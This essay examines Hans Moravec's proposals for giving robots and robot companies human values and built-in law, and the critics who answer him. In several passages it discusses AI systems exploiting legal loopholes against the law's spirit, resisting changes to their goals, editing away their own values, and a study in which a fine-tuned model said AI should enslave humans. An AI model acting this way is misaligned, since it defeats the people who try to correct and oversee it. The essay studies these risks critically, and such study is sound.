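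In one of Moravec's examples, a robot acts without being given an order. Someone tells it that the water is running in the bathtub. The robot adds the flow to its simulation, foresees what Moravec calls "an undesirable overflow", and goes to turn off the tap. The simulation can predict water on the bathroom floor, but the robot's judgment that this is undesirable has to come from its conditioning.

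Moravec thought the minds of robot companies might work like those of fourth-generation robots. Immensely powerful reasoning and simulation would plan their actions, while "much simpler" conditioning modules, or sets of axioms, would define which outcomes were desirable. The machine's values would therefore depend on some of its simplest parts. Better reasoning would not correct a mistake in those parts, and it would help the machine find more ways to satisfy them, including ways the programmers had never imagined.

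### Robot love

Moravec told Blair that love would come naturally to a robot designed to serve someone. The robot would estimate what makes its owner happy and adjust its behaviour to make her happier. A second robot watching it would conclude that it was acting lovingly. The first robot could apply the same test to itself and say, "I was loving." Moravec explained fear similarly, as slowing down, looking more carefully or moving away at hints of danger. He added that not every human emotion would be desirable in a robot, so somebody would have to choose which ones it had.

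Even if this is only loving behaviour, that may not matter much to the owner. If she is old and lives alone, steady attention from a machine that feels nothing could be worth more to her than the affection of a son who never visits. It matters more that the robot aims at her happiness, which can differ from her good. A heavy drinker, for example, may be happier with another bottle. But Moravec told Platt that a fourth-generation robot would explain why something you want to do isn't what you should do, "because it loves you". To do that, the robot needs some idea of what is good for its owner, and she may disagree with that idea. Moravec's only explanation of why the robot would have her best interests at heart was "that's how it's programmed".

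A robot that knows how to cheer up its owner also knows a good deal about how to sell her things, and it will itself be a company's product. In *The Age of Robots*, companies competing for customers develop increasingly accurate models of human psychology and use them to manipulate people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers".

Robot love is also directed at an owner rather than at humanity. If two neighbours quarrel over a fence, each robot can be perfectly loving and help its owner win. Moravec's phrase "our goals and values" obscures this difficulty, because people's goals often conflict.

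### Knowing, acting and keeping

To share human values, a robot must know what people value, act on it, and keep doing so as it redesigns itself. Moravec treats these three achievements as one. He makes a good case that robots would acquire the knowledge. A household robot that could not predict what would upset its owner would sell badly, so manufacturers would have good reason to improve its model of her.

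Moravec's case that robots would act on what they know is weaker, because it depends on the conditioning modules, which will be most reliable where owners can see a mistake and correct it.

Moravec gives very little reason to expect machines to keep human values once they design their own successors. A robot told to make a smarter robot might find that a module punishing breakages slows its experiments, and leave the module out of the new model. *The Universal Robot* describes machines as sharing our goals, but also predicts that they would "slowly develop a volition and purposes of their own". Both could be true if the new purposes grew out of the old ones, as children's often do, but that would need an argument, because children also grow up to want things that would have appalled their parents.

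The same essay illustrates how quickly redesign could start. Moravec imagines a surgeon transferring a person's mind, layer by layer, into a computer, where it can run ten thousand times faster. The mind already has human values, so nobody has to build them in. But it now gets bored too soon, so it alters its own program to get bored more slowly. Many more changes follow, and soon its old friends complain that it has become more like a machine than the human they knew. Moravec responds, "That's life." If a mind that began as a person would edit its human traits so soon because they got in the way, a robot built by other robots would have even less reason to keep them.

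By 2000, Moravec was comparing tame superintelligences to grown-up children, some of whom "can be convinced" to care for their elderly parents. He warned that such relationships need advance planning and diligent maintenance. That maintenance is possible only if someone is able to do it and the machine allows it. He thought the future belonged to the "wild" intelligences beyond our constraints.

### Do values come with intelligence?

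Some of Moravec's admirers doubted that anyone could control such machines. In a July 1999 exchange on the Extropians' mailing list, preserved in a message from Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), *Re: Robots in Social Positions*, Billy Brown objected that "this sort of mind control" works only on something less intelligent than you are. Robert Bradbury disagreed. He cited three of Moravec's examples, including the chess computer Deep Blue and a program that drove a car, as software that was already beginning to approach human intelligence. But he admitted that such software had no mind as such, which undermines it as a counterexample.

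Moravec gave a better answer in *The Age of Robots*, where he wrote that enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance because the slave has inherited needs of his own, whereas "a robot can be constructed to enjoy the role". People would not have to outwit a machine that already wanted the same things they did. This answers Brown only if engineers succeed in making the machine want the right things, and two later arguments suggest they could easily fail.

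In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A machine far more intelligent than humans could, for example, have the sole aim of calculating the digits of pi. If he is right, neither high intelligence nor a thorough knowledge of human customs, such as candlelit dinners, would give a robot a reason to please people. Moravec's design illustrates the thesis because it separates reasoning from the modules that decide what is desirable, so an engineer could replace those modules without changing the robot's intelligence.

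The second argument, from Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), is that a future not shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance of human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile, and that losing even one of them could ruin it. His example was boredom, which Moravec's transferred mind reduces. A mind with nearly all our values but no boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. Yudkowsky may exaggerate, since people differ a good deal in what they value, and few of us think a future run by someone with different tastes would be worthless. But nearly everyone gets bored, whatever they think about music or God, and a machine might lack something so common that nobody had thought to mention it.

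Moravec's best reply is that his robots would arrive gradually. The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. Bostrom himself allowed that one might predict a machine's motives from its designers' intentions, or from a human mind it was copied from. In Moravec's scheme, manufacturers could learn from decades of customer complaints. A missing value would first cause a minor failure, such as a spoiled dinner, while the robot was still no cleverer than a mouse, and the company could add a module before releasing the next model. Once the values were right, the machine would have a reason to protect them. Bostrom argued that most agents would resist changes to their final goals, since a future self with different goals would no longer pursue the present ones.

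Decades in people's homes would be an excellent way to discover what had been left out of the robots' values, which is a good reply to the charge that human values are too complicated to get right. This method works less well for faults that ordinary housework never exposes. Observing a mouse-brained robot can't reveal whether it would deceive its owner if it were clever enough to get away with it. A machine that protects its goals will also protect any mistaken ones.

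### Language models as a test

The machines that now come closest to inheriting human culture are language models, which have no bodies. They first learn by predicting the next word in vast quantities of text, most of it written by people. Companies then train them further, often by rewarding answers that people prefer, a more elaborate version of telling a machine "good!" or "bad!".

Moravec expected robots to learn by conditioning first and to model human feelings ten years later. Language models acquire these abilities in the opposite order, which should help. A trainer who rewards a considerate answer can strengthen a pattern the model has already learned from thousands of descriptions of considerate people, instead of trying to build consideration from signals such as collisions and battery levels. But the model has also learned from descriptions of liars and tyrants.

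In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security flaw, without any warning. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

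In a comparison version, the users said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, and training on the same flaws did not produce the broader change. The apparent purpose of the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself. So the model had learned enough about people to connect a hidden flaw with bad intentions, and training on such flaws made it behave more like someone who has them. This supports Moravec's claim about what machines would learn from people, but counts against his claim about how they would act. Because the questions were specially chosen, the 20 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use, but the experiment shows that a narrow change in training can widely alter how a model uses what it has inherited.

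Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied what models prefer without such tampering. They repeatedly made models choose between two of 500 described outcomes and tested whether the choices fitted a single scale of value. The fit was better in more capable models. The scale included some values that few people would defend. GPT-4o, for example, valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. A forced choice between descriptions is weak evidence of what a model would do when something was at stake, and it may partly reflect the wording of the question. Still, probably no one at OpenAI chose that ranking, so training on human culture can produce preferences that neither the engineers nor most of the public share.

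The researchers also tried to change a model's preferences. They had to decide whose values it should have instead, a question Moravec left open when he wrote of "our goals and values", and they chose those of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's political bias fell, and the new preferences carried over to situations outside its training.

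## Robot companies with human law built in

Law is one answer to the question of whose values a machine should have. People in any large society want conflicting things, and their laws record which of those wants they have agreed to respect for the time being. Law is also already written down, unlike most of what parents teach their children. Moravec proposed building human law, perhaps all of corporate law, into the goals of robot companies. He needed the companies to obey the law because, under his plan for the mid-twenty-first century, nearly everyone would depend on them for an income.

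### Retirement from birth

The plan starts from a problem with money. Moravec expected people to move into jobs serving and amusing one another as robots took over farming and manufacturing. A barber can cut an actor's hair and spend the money on a theatre ticket, but both also have to buy food, and that money goes to the companies that produce it. Today some of it comes back when farmers and factory workers get haircuts, but robots would not buy haircuts. Money would therefore pile up in the automated industries, and in what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme" robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford.

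The companies' owners would still have money to spend, so trade wouldn't stop altogether. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec compared the result to feudal society, with robots as the serfs, shareholders as the lords, and everyone else scraping a living from what the lords spent. He doubted that a majority with votes and plenty of free time would put up with this. James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested in the early 1980s that every citizen should receive shares in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec's version used taxes instead. American Social Security already worked mainly by moving money from workers to pensioners, and he expected general taxation to help fund it once the baby boomers retired. Taxes on robot companies could then supply a growing share of the money, while the government gradually lowered the retirement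 age to birth.

Moravec told Blair he had reached this conclusion "despite my free-market reflexes". He saw no point in giving people strong incentives to work harder when even the best of them could not compete with the machines. He knew governments could pay out the money under another name, but he liked "pension" because he was describing the retirement of the human race.

The choice between shares and a pension affects how secure people would be. Albus's citizens would own shares in the companies, but could sell them and squander the proceeds. Moravec's pensioners could not sell their pensions, but every year they would have to collect the tax from companies far cleverer than themselves. Owning the companies might not have given people much more control. They would own them "only nominally", according to *Robots* (1999), an article in The Futurist on Moravec's second book.

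Moravec expected large countries to matter less and small communities, which he called tribes, to set many of the taxes. A tribe that taxed robot companies too heavily would drive them away and lose the revenue. He thought tribes would learn to keep taxes modest, as earlier tribes had learned not to exhaust their hunting grounds. But if every tribe undercuts its neighbours to attract industry, taxes could fall too low to fund a pension that people can live on. Moravec seems to have seen this danger, at least for poor countries. He told Blair that a robot company settling in a country should have to pay taxes to the people there, under international regulations if necessary, and that the arrangement needed "a little bit of human collusion".

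### Why only humans would vote

Voters would decide the taxes, so the pension would be safe only while people controlled the vote. Moravec saw "no precedent or motivation" for extending the vote to robots, and described it as one of the very few advantages that humans would keep. On his timetable, nobody would need human labour by 2050, so people could no longer threaten to strike. Their votes would still count, however slow they were compared with machines. If robots could vote too, human votes would quickly lose their value, because factories could soon make enough robots to outnumber any human electorate.

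The political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig had already considered the possibility in a 1981 article, which Harris (2022) describes in *The History of AI Rights Research*. He cited a psychologist's prediction that twenty-first-century societies would be arguing about whether robots should vote, and added that it would be "but a small step" from there to government by AI. This supports Moravec's decision to exclude robots, but it also suggests that people would have to keep defending that decision. Men with property once saw little reason to give the vote to labourers or women, but they or their successors eventually did.

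Keeping the vote would protect people only if they could also make up their own minds. The voters would be the same people companies had learned to manipulate as customers, and a company that can persuade people to take a holiday they never wanted can probably persuade them to support a lower corporate tax. Moravec proposed including human-rights provisions in the companies' built-in law, but an appealing advertisement for a tax cut might not breach any of them.

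### Law as a motive

Moravec pointed out that company law already applies to things that aren't human. A corporation can own property and make contracts, but it has no right to life. Courts can fine it, restrict its operations or dissolve it, even if it has no human employees to imprison. But the authorities have to catch a company before they can punish it, and catching a superhuman one might be difficult. He therefore wanted to control companies in advance, by "intrusions directly into their software".

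The intrusions would go into each company's conditioning modules, or into equivalent sets of axioms. Moravec called the result an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov's robots must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect themselves unless that would break either of the other laws. A robot company would have far more rules, including human rights and anti-trust provisions, with weights to settle conflicts between them.

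A built-in penalty can deter a company when a fine would not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can earn 100 in a year by an honest plan, or 120 by evading tax. The fine for evasion is 50, but inspectors catch only one evader in five, so the fine costs the company 10 on average. Evasion is then worth 110, and a company that cares only about earnings will evade. Now suppose that the conditioning modules subtract 50 from the score of any plan that involves evasion, whether or not an inspector would find out. Evasion then scores 70, so the company chooses the honest plan.

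The company then finds a third plan. The law taxes companies that have no human workers, so the company could hire a man to press a button every morning. It would earn 115 after paying him. This plan complies with the letter of the law, so the modules subtract nothing. The company hires the man because the button plan scores 115, compared with 100 for honesty and 70 for evasion.

Moravec expected this kind of behaviour, writing that such companies would have "no desire to cheat" but might sometimes find "creative interpretations of the laws". The company with the button hasn't cheated, at least as its modules define cheating. The modules penalise what lawmakers described, and better reasoning helps the company find what the lawmakers left out. So as the companies became more intelligent, their laws would need more exact wording.

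Moravec's remedy was a tuning period in which people would adjust the built-in laws until the companies followed the spirit of those laws. In the example, lawmakers could add a penalty of 20 for sham jobs. This would lower the value of the button plan to 95, so the company would go back to paying its taxes, at least until it found another lawful plan worth more than 100.

Tuning might work if new loopholes became rarer and less profitable over time, as often happens with the rules of a sport. But Moravec's companies would have to bring out new products constantly to survive, and the law would not describe many of the resulting transactions. He admitted that robots would be a "moving target" for voters, but answered that the instruments of control would also grow more powerful. That is plausible, since people could use machines to look for loopholes before the companies found them, though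 they would then have to trust those machines.

Lawmakers could also make the penalties too heavy. Moravec thought properly adjusted companies would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". That would be good if the alternative were murder, but a company that supplies a town's insulin might also shut itself down because it had missed a filing deadline. Lawmakers would have to weight the penalties so that companies cared enough about each law but not too much, and Moravec did not explain how they would find the right numbers.

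### Police clauses, anti-trust clauses and customers

Even with well-tuned laws, Moravec expected an occasional rogue, a robot or company with superhuman intelligence and "unpleasant goals". A rogue could result from an accident, a malicious person, or an unforeseen interaction between programs. He therefore wanted to add police clauses to the core laws, which would lead lawful companies to act together against outlaws so that people would not have to fight superhuman machines themselves. The companies might refuse to trade with a rogue, and could use force if that failed.

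Anti-trust clauses would make companies divide when they grew too large. This would preserve variety and help the police clauses work. A rogue among ten companies of about equal strength would face nine opponents, but if it had grown as strong as the other nine combined, they could not be sure of winning.

The two kinds of clause conflict slightly, because companies would have to cooperate closely enough to defeat a rogue while anti-trust law limited their collusion on everything else. The conflict is probably manageable, since competing companies already share information about fraud without fixing prices.

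Loopholes are harder to police. The company with the button-presser has broken no law, so the police clauses give its rivals no reason to act. If every company has the same built-in law, a loophole that works for one will probably work for the rest. The clauses would therefore protect people well against a single company going wrong, but much less well if all of them did so together.

Moravec also wanted the built-in laws to limit the powers that companies could sell to people, because a company that would never attack anyone could still supply a customer with the means to do it. He thought ordinary human violence would do little harm in a world full of robot bodyguards and physicians.

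The last influence on the companies was consumer demand. Moravec expected basic goods to become too cheap to be very profitable, so most companies would have to keep inventing things that people wanted just to pay their taxes. Those that failed to interest customers would go out of business, so millions of people could shape what robots became by choosing what to buy.

But the customers would be spending pensions funded by taxes on the companies. Suppose the companies pay 100 in tax, and people spend all of it on their products. Each company has good reason to compete for a share of that 100. As a group, though, the companies only get back what they paid, and they have given away the goods as well. They would be better off if they stopped paying the tax and stopped serving people. Competition for customers can therefore discipline a single company, but only their built-in law gives the companies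 as a group a reason to keep supporting humans.

### "It is unstable"

In his 1995 interview with Moravec, Platt asked whether the companies would look for loopholes, as businesses already do, and whether they might steal from one another and cheat on their taxes. Moravec replied that a malfunction could always produce a rogue, and described the police and anti-trust clauses. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed fundamentally unstable.

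Moravec agreed that the arrangement was unstable and said everything would depend on how people created it. He said that designing the machines and the laws to control them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does" and would occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century.

Moravec made a safety claim in the full sense. He named specific mechanisms, expected some of them to fail, proposed others to contain the damage, and, to his credit, agreed when an interviewer told him that the whole arrangement might not hold.

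However, Moravec answered Platt's question about loopholes by talking about malfunctions. A company that exploits a loophole is working as its designers built it, so police clauses aimed at rogues don't answer the question. Moravec's essay had the beginnings of an answer in its discussion of creative interpretations and tuning, but he didn't use it in the interview.

Moravec also drew no practical conclusion from the instability, such as a test that robot companies must pass before they operate. He had proposed screening household robots' conditioning modules in simulation before anyone used them. Similar screening might have caught the button-presser, but he did not extend the idea to corporate law. He left the drafting of those laws to the best minds of a later generation, and his own immediate project was a domestic robot that could find its way around a cluttered house.

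Moravec's concern for safety was probably sincere, but it did not shape the rest of his thinking. He thought the laws were enormously important work for someone to do, but never made the arrival of robot companies depend on whether the laws succeeded. According to Platt, he expected success to bring comfort and plenty "at least for a while". Even well-written laws would need human voters to maintain them, which companies orphaned in space would not have.

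### Rivals that watch one another

Some readers thought Moravec's most useful idea was the variety of machines rather than the laws inside them. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, the science fiction writer David Brin argues that people who fear an overwhelmingly clever AI should give it equally clever rivals with an interest in stopping it. He calls this reciprocal accountability. He models it on the checks and balances of the American constitution and on competition between companies, which have imperfectly limited the power of rulers and monopolists.

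Nearly twenty years after Moravec's *Mind Children* appeared, a Foresight Institute web post of the same name quoted Brin's hope for a diversity of "mega minds" that hold each other to account. The post described Moravec's book as perhaps the earliest and most influential account of this approach. Brin was still arguing for the approach in Jacobs' *If When podcast interview with David Brin transcript* (2023).

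Brin also doubts the other half of Moravec's scheme. He doesn't think companies and nations would bother to build in anything like Asimov's laws, and he expects clever machines to "become lawyers" and interpret their laws however they like. Moravec worries about such creative interpretations too, but Brin thinks tuning won't prevent them. He would rely on the machines' interests instead. A company that pays its full taxes and loses business to the company with the button-presser has a reason to complain to voters. This is an improvement on police clauses, which would do nothing in that case because nobody has broken the law.

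But the honest company could also hire a button-presser and gain 15 a year. Rivals expose a trick when they can't copy it, or when exposing it is more profitable. If the trick is easy to copy and people bear the cost, competition may spread it instead of ending it.

The transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov raised a more general objection, which the Foresight post quotes. He argued that many possible minds would not care about an invitation to join human society, because the motives that make people care evolved over millions of years of living in groups. The post accepted this but argued that it made little difference, because the advantages of belonging to a civilisation would be so great that no rational machine would stay out.

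Perhaps they would be, but a machine could get most of those advantages by dealing fairly with other machines. Farmers who compete and closely watch each other's fences and scales can have an honest market among themselves without doing much for the hens. Brin recognises the problem. He suggests that people might still have resources that could tip the balance between rival AIs, and that friendly AIs could warn us when others were tricking us. He admits that this "sounds iffy" and asks whether anyone can think of another way to give us leverage.

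In Moravec's plan, people have leverage because they vote, tax the companies and spend the proceeds, and the companies' built-in law makes them respect these powers. If Brin is right that the machines will argue their way out of the law, people lose the leverage that would make them worth having as allies. Rivalry between machines can help enforce an arrangement that favours humans, but it is unlikely to create one.

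### Built to enjoy it

Moravec's companies would compete with one another but would not be free. He wrote that people should have few qualms about keeping even very superior thinking machines in "disenfranchised bondage". Easton, reviewing *Robot* in Analog (1999), described its robots as "programmed to be happy slaves".

The philosopher Peter Asaro objected to this in *Hans Moravec, Robot. Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, his review of the book in *Minds and Machines* (Asaro, 2001). Harris reports that Asaro found the book's treatment of what people might owe to robots cursory and unconvincing. Asaro complained that Moravec wanted to keep the robots enslaved while also maintaining that they would be "just as conscious and sensitive as humans".

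Moravec had already answered in 1993 that engineers could build a robot to enjoy its role. He saw natural precedents in the worker castes of social insects and in mothers who sacrifice themselves for their young. The answer has some force, because much of the horror of slavery lies in the violence it takes to make people live against their wishes, and a robot that wanted nothing more than to serve would not need to be forced.

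Moravec's precedents are weaker than they look. A worker bee raises her own relatives and a mother protects her own child, but neither has a designer who arranged her desires so that he could live off her work. If a company could raise children to love cleaning and want nothing else, the children might be content, but most people would still think the company had wronged them. One can reply that this upbringing took away other lives the children could have had, whereas a robot built for service never had another nature to lose. That distinction is fair, but it is awkward for Moravec because he asked people to think of robots as their children.

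Moravec can't easily defend the robots' bondage by denying that they would feel anything. If they felt nothing, it would harm nobody, but we would also find it harder to take comfort in them as our descendants, because parents who hope to live on through their children usually hope those children will be conscious.

In a 1960 passage that Harris quotes, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, set aside the cruelty of slavery and raised a practical difficulty with it. He observed that owners want slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but the more intelligent a slave is, the more he will insist on doing things his own way. Moravec's answer deals with a slave who resents his orders, but not with one who is eager to obey and far better than his owner at deciding what the orders allow, like the company with the button-presser.

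Asaro's objection also bears on the pension. Moravec relied on voters to keep robots from voting, but he also expected robots to talk about their feelings and be good company. Some voters would probably come to believe that the robots were conscious and that keeping them in bondage was wrong. If those voters won, robots would get the vote and a say in the taxes that supported every human on Earth.

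## Ex-humans and the loss of human law in space

Moravec planned to build human law into robot companies, but this could not be done with human beings. A person who turned herself into a machine would have a company's powers without its restraints, and Moravec thought she would be too dangerous to stay on Earth. He proposed that such people, whom he called ex-humans, give up their legal standing as humans and leave. In space they would meet ex-companies, the space divisions of failed robot firms, and he called both groups Exes. No voters would govern the Exes, and he expected them to develop much faster than anyone on Earth, so the long-run survival of human values would depend mainly on whether the Exes kept those values.

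### Two ways out of the body

Moravec's best-known method for leaving the body is an operation he describes in *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon works on a patient who stays awake. It prepares a program that does the same job as a small part of her brain, then gives her a button. While she holds the button down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the nearby nerve cells, and the program takes over from them. Once she is satisfied that she feels no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the tissue and moves on to the next layer. When her skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out its hand, her old body goes into spasms and dies, and she finds herself in a new one "of the style, color, and material of your choice".

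In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), Moravec described a slower route that needs no such operation. In it, an old woman wears a harness that relays sights, sounds and touch to her from a distant robot and makes the robot copy her movements. As her own eyes and muscles fail, she connects her nerves directly to the electronics. After that she hardly needs the rest of her body, and her brain lives on in a vat. Because the brain evolved to last only one lifetime, its parts eventually fail too, and she replaces each one with an electronic equivalent until none of the original remains.

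The slow route would be harder to regulate, because every step in it is a medical repair. Cochlear implants, one of Moravec's examples, already stimulate the auditory nerve directly, and nobody proposes exiling the people who use them. A law that exiles people for becoming machines has to specify the point at which repairs turn a person into one.

### The exile bargain

Moravec worried about enhanced people because, as he wrote in *The Age of Robots*, a biological human is "not bound by corporate law" and could become "something seriously dangerous if transformed into an extensible robot". If a robot company and an equally powerful enhanced man could each gain by diverting a river away from a town, the company's built-in law would count against the plan, while the man would be restrained only by his conscience and his fear of the police. He would have less to fear from the police with every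 improvement he made to himself.

Moravec considered banning such enhancements. He expected some people to want them enough to pursue them in secret, with "very ugly confrontations" when the authorities found out. But if the law allowed everything, people with unlimited power might trample Earth, by accident if not on purpose. His compromise was to let people on Earth improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds", and to let them go further only if they left the planet.

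Anyone who took this way out would give up her standing as a human being, including her pension, her vote, the protection of the corporate police and the right to live on Earth. In return she would get complete freedom in space and a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable homestead there. Moravec thought voters might even let one copy of a person stay behind, psychologically altered to prefer staying, while the public helped pay for "an emboldened edition" to emigrate.

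He repeated these terms in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* a year later. The passages on banishment also appear in the fifth chapter of *Robot*, and Jim Fehlinger copied them from there to a transhumanist mailing list in January 2001. According to the publisher's description of *Robot*, many of our descendants will become ex-humans "in a bid for immortality".

The bargain would help protect the people who stay by removing the most dangerous individuals before they grow, but it also ends any influence over them. Moravec promised ex-humans freedom from "help or hindrance from home", so Earth would be sending its most ambitious minds into space, where nobody could tax, inspect or restrain them. He relied on the size of space, where a superintelligence could grow for a very long time before it had much effect. In case some of them came back, he suggested extending the companies' police clauses to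 planetary defence, though he later expected that defence to fail against the Exes' successors.

### Penrose and the button

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose doubted that a person who accepted the bargain would still be there to enjoy it. In *Matter Over Mind* (1990), his review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books, he quoted Moravec's description of the brain operation at length and called it one of the book's "more horrific passages". He argued that many parts of the brain do such subtle work that a volunteer might not notice when a small part stopped working. As the surgeon removed more, less and less of her conscious self would remain to notice. Her awareness could fade completely, however well the computer performed afterwards.

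Moravec's button does not resolve this. If the program sends the right signals to the rest of the patient's brain, she will report no difference whether or not she has lost something. If the program is faulty, it may damage her ability to notice the fault, much as some stroke patients insist that they can move a paralysed arm. Penrose's argument does not show that the patient would fade away, but it does mean that her report is poor evidence that she hasn't.

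More broadly, Penrose complained that Moravec had assumed a controversial theory without telling his readers it was controversial. Moravec held that the right computation is conscious whatever carries it out, whether a brain, a computer or a set of cogs. The philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does, but denied that the simulation would be conscious. Penrose himself had argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that conscious thought depends on physical processes no computer can imitate, and that an adequate simulation is therefore impossible.

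These views imply different futures in space. If Penrose is right, the operation fails, and other people could eventually tell, because the program couldn't do some things that the patient could. If Searle is right, the operation appears to succeed, but what leaves for the asteroids with the patient's severance payment has her memories and manners and no experiences. Penrose found this prospect dismal, because people would have handed over their authority, and even their bodies, to machines that felt nothing.

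Moravec set out his account of machine consciousness while arguing with other people. He answered Penrose in *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* (1992), which appeared in a volume from a librarians' conference, and later reviewed Penrose's next book on the mind in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995). In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (1999), he answered Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese Room. Searle had imagined a man who carries on an intelligent conversation by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding a word of it. Moravec calculated that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of work, and billions of notes, for each second of conversation. He thought the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper, and that Searle was wrong to look for it in the man's head.

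That would explain how a machine could understand things. To explain how it could have experiences of its own, Moravec started from the fact that people attribute thoughts and feelings to one another. A machine that can do this can also attribute thoughts and feelings to itself. He believed this was enough to give a mind an inner life, whatever it was made of. The ex-human would then be conscious because she considered herself conscious, as she had before the operation.

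This is a serious theory, and several philosophers hold something like it, but it can seem too easy, since a man who attributes great wealth to himself does not become rich. Moravec could reply that consciousness is different, because if it seems to you that you are in pain, then you are. But "seems" here already refers to an experience, and Searle would deny that the machine has any. Hilary Putnam had objected that if consciousness depends on interpreting a physical pattern in the right way, then the moving particles of a rock would also be conscious under some interpretation. Many people would take that consequence as a refutation, but Moravec accepted it. In *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"* (1999), he reported that Putnam had given up the approach for this reason, and suggested that worlds hidden in unexpected places were no longer so hard to believe in.

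The dispute over consciousness matters more to anyone considering the operation than to the people who would live near the result. A simulation that behaves exactly like a kind woman will treat its neighbours kindly even if Searle is right that it feels nothing. So one could accept Moravec's view of consciousness and still wonder whether the ex-human would go on behaving as she used to.

### Hayles and the missing body

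The literary scholar Katherine Hayles raised an objection that bears more directly on behaviour. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she doubted that mind and body could be separated at all, and even if they could, she saw no reason to expect a mind to remain the same in a completely different medium. She traced Moravec's idea to the 1940s, when Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener defined information independently of whatever carries it. From there, she argued, it was a small step to think of a person as a pattern that could pass unchanged from one material to another. She called the brain operation the "Moravec test", a successor to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can think.

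Moravec had accepted much of this four years earlier. In his 1995 essay he wrote that "humans need a sense of body". He noted that a person floating in a dark, silent tank of water at body temperature starts to hallucinate after twelve hours, because the mind searches for a signal and finds only noise. A transferred mind would therefore need a body, or at least a convincing simulation of one, to stay sane.

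But Moravec did not think a human mind could keep the simulation for long. In the same essay, he imagined a later stage of the Exes' expansion, when they live mostly as software and have to earn the computing time they run on. A human mind there would have to translate everything it met into something it could see or touch, so other programs might appear as animals and sums of money as gold coins. It would then have to turn these pictures back into abstract ideas before it could think about them. Rivals that skipped both steps would be faster and cheaper to run.

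To economise, the ex-human stops simulating details she doesn't notice. She then replaces some of her innermost mental processes with better programs bought from the artificial intelligences around her. After enough of these purchases, no trace of her old body remains, and Moravec concluded that the resulting mind would be "hardly human: it will have become an AI".

That concedes Hayles's point, at least about anyone who has to compete. It also has a consequence for decency that Moravec did not discuss. Some of what stops people from being cruel is physical: their stomachs turn, their faces go hot with shame, and they find a stranger's scream hard to ignore. A simulated body could reproduce these reactions, but an ex-human would be likely to cut them to save money. She might replace them with a principle against cruelty, which might even be more reliable than disgust, since disgust is easily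 misled and sometimes reflects prejudice. However, she would have to choose to do this and pay for it when she was already short of money.

### How companies lose their laws

Ex-companies, by contrast, start with elaborate laws and no human past. Moravec expected taxes to drive robot companies into space, because voters would heavily tax large and dangerous facilities on Earth while competition forced the companies to do ever more ambitious research. A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid to build a laboratory of almost any size from local material. The laboratory would send designs for new products to the parent company and receive news of their sales.

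As long as the parent company stayed in business, its laboratory would keep what Moravec called "terrestrial concerns". But companies would often fail in such a competitive market. When one did, its laboratory would have no owner, no customers and nobody to pay tax to. The law would remain in its conditioning modules, but Moravec argued that the law would come to matter less, because an ex-company would rarely meet a situation to which the law applied and would go on redesigning itself without any voters to direct the changes.

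These two processes would probably affect different laws. An ex-company has no patients, so a rule against selling unsafe medicine would never affect its plans, and a later redesign could drop the rule without anyone noticing, much as fish in dark caves gradually lose their eyes. An anti-trust rule, by contrast, requires the company to split in two when it grows too large, which may happen quite soon on a rich asteroid. Neglect alone would not remove this rule, because it prevents the company from doing something it could otherwise do.

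A well-built company might not want to remove its legal module, if Bostrom is right that most agents would protect their goals. But lawmakers would have written the modules for life on Earth, where courts and inspectors could settle what each word meant. An ex-company would have to interpret them alone. It might sincerely decide that "market share" has no meaning where there is no market, and that a rule limiting market share therefore permits it to grow.

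Ex-humans would have no mandatory law to lose. Moravec expected the difference between the two kinds of Ex to fade anyway, because both would constantly redesign themselves and trade advice on how to do it. If a woman bought her reasoning from a former pharmaceutical laboratory, and the laboratory copied her way of bargaining, the two would already be somewhat alike. After many such exchanges, an observer could not easily tell which had once been human. Moravec still expected total variety to increase, because individual Exes would pursue very different ambitions.

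This mixing weakens the hope that ex-humans would look after human interests. An ex-human might begin with relatives on Earth and some loyalty to them. But if Exes exchange parts freely, that loyalty is one of the parts, and other Exes have no special reason to want it.

### Why choose to become a psychopath?

Moravec nevertheless expected most Exes to behave well. He wrote that ex-companies would probably keep much of corporate law and that ex-humans would probably "remain humanly decent--why choose to become a psychopath?"

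Moravec argued that a prudent Ex would hesitate to change old habits whose benefits it could not calculate. Even a superintelligence would struggle to predict the behaviour of beings more complex than itself, and testing a prototype would reveal only the problems that appear quickly.

People who become callous seldom choose to. Suppose a rival absorbs an ex-human's closest friend, and she reduces her grief to keep working. A century later she reduces the guilt that slows her in negotiations. Each change looks reasonable when she makes it, and she never considers whether to become a psychopath. The transferred mind in *The Universal Robot* likewise edited its boredom for convenience.

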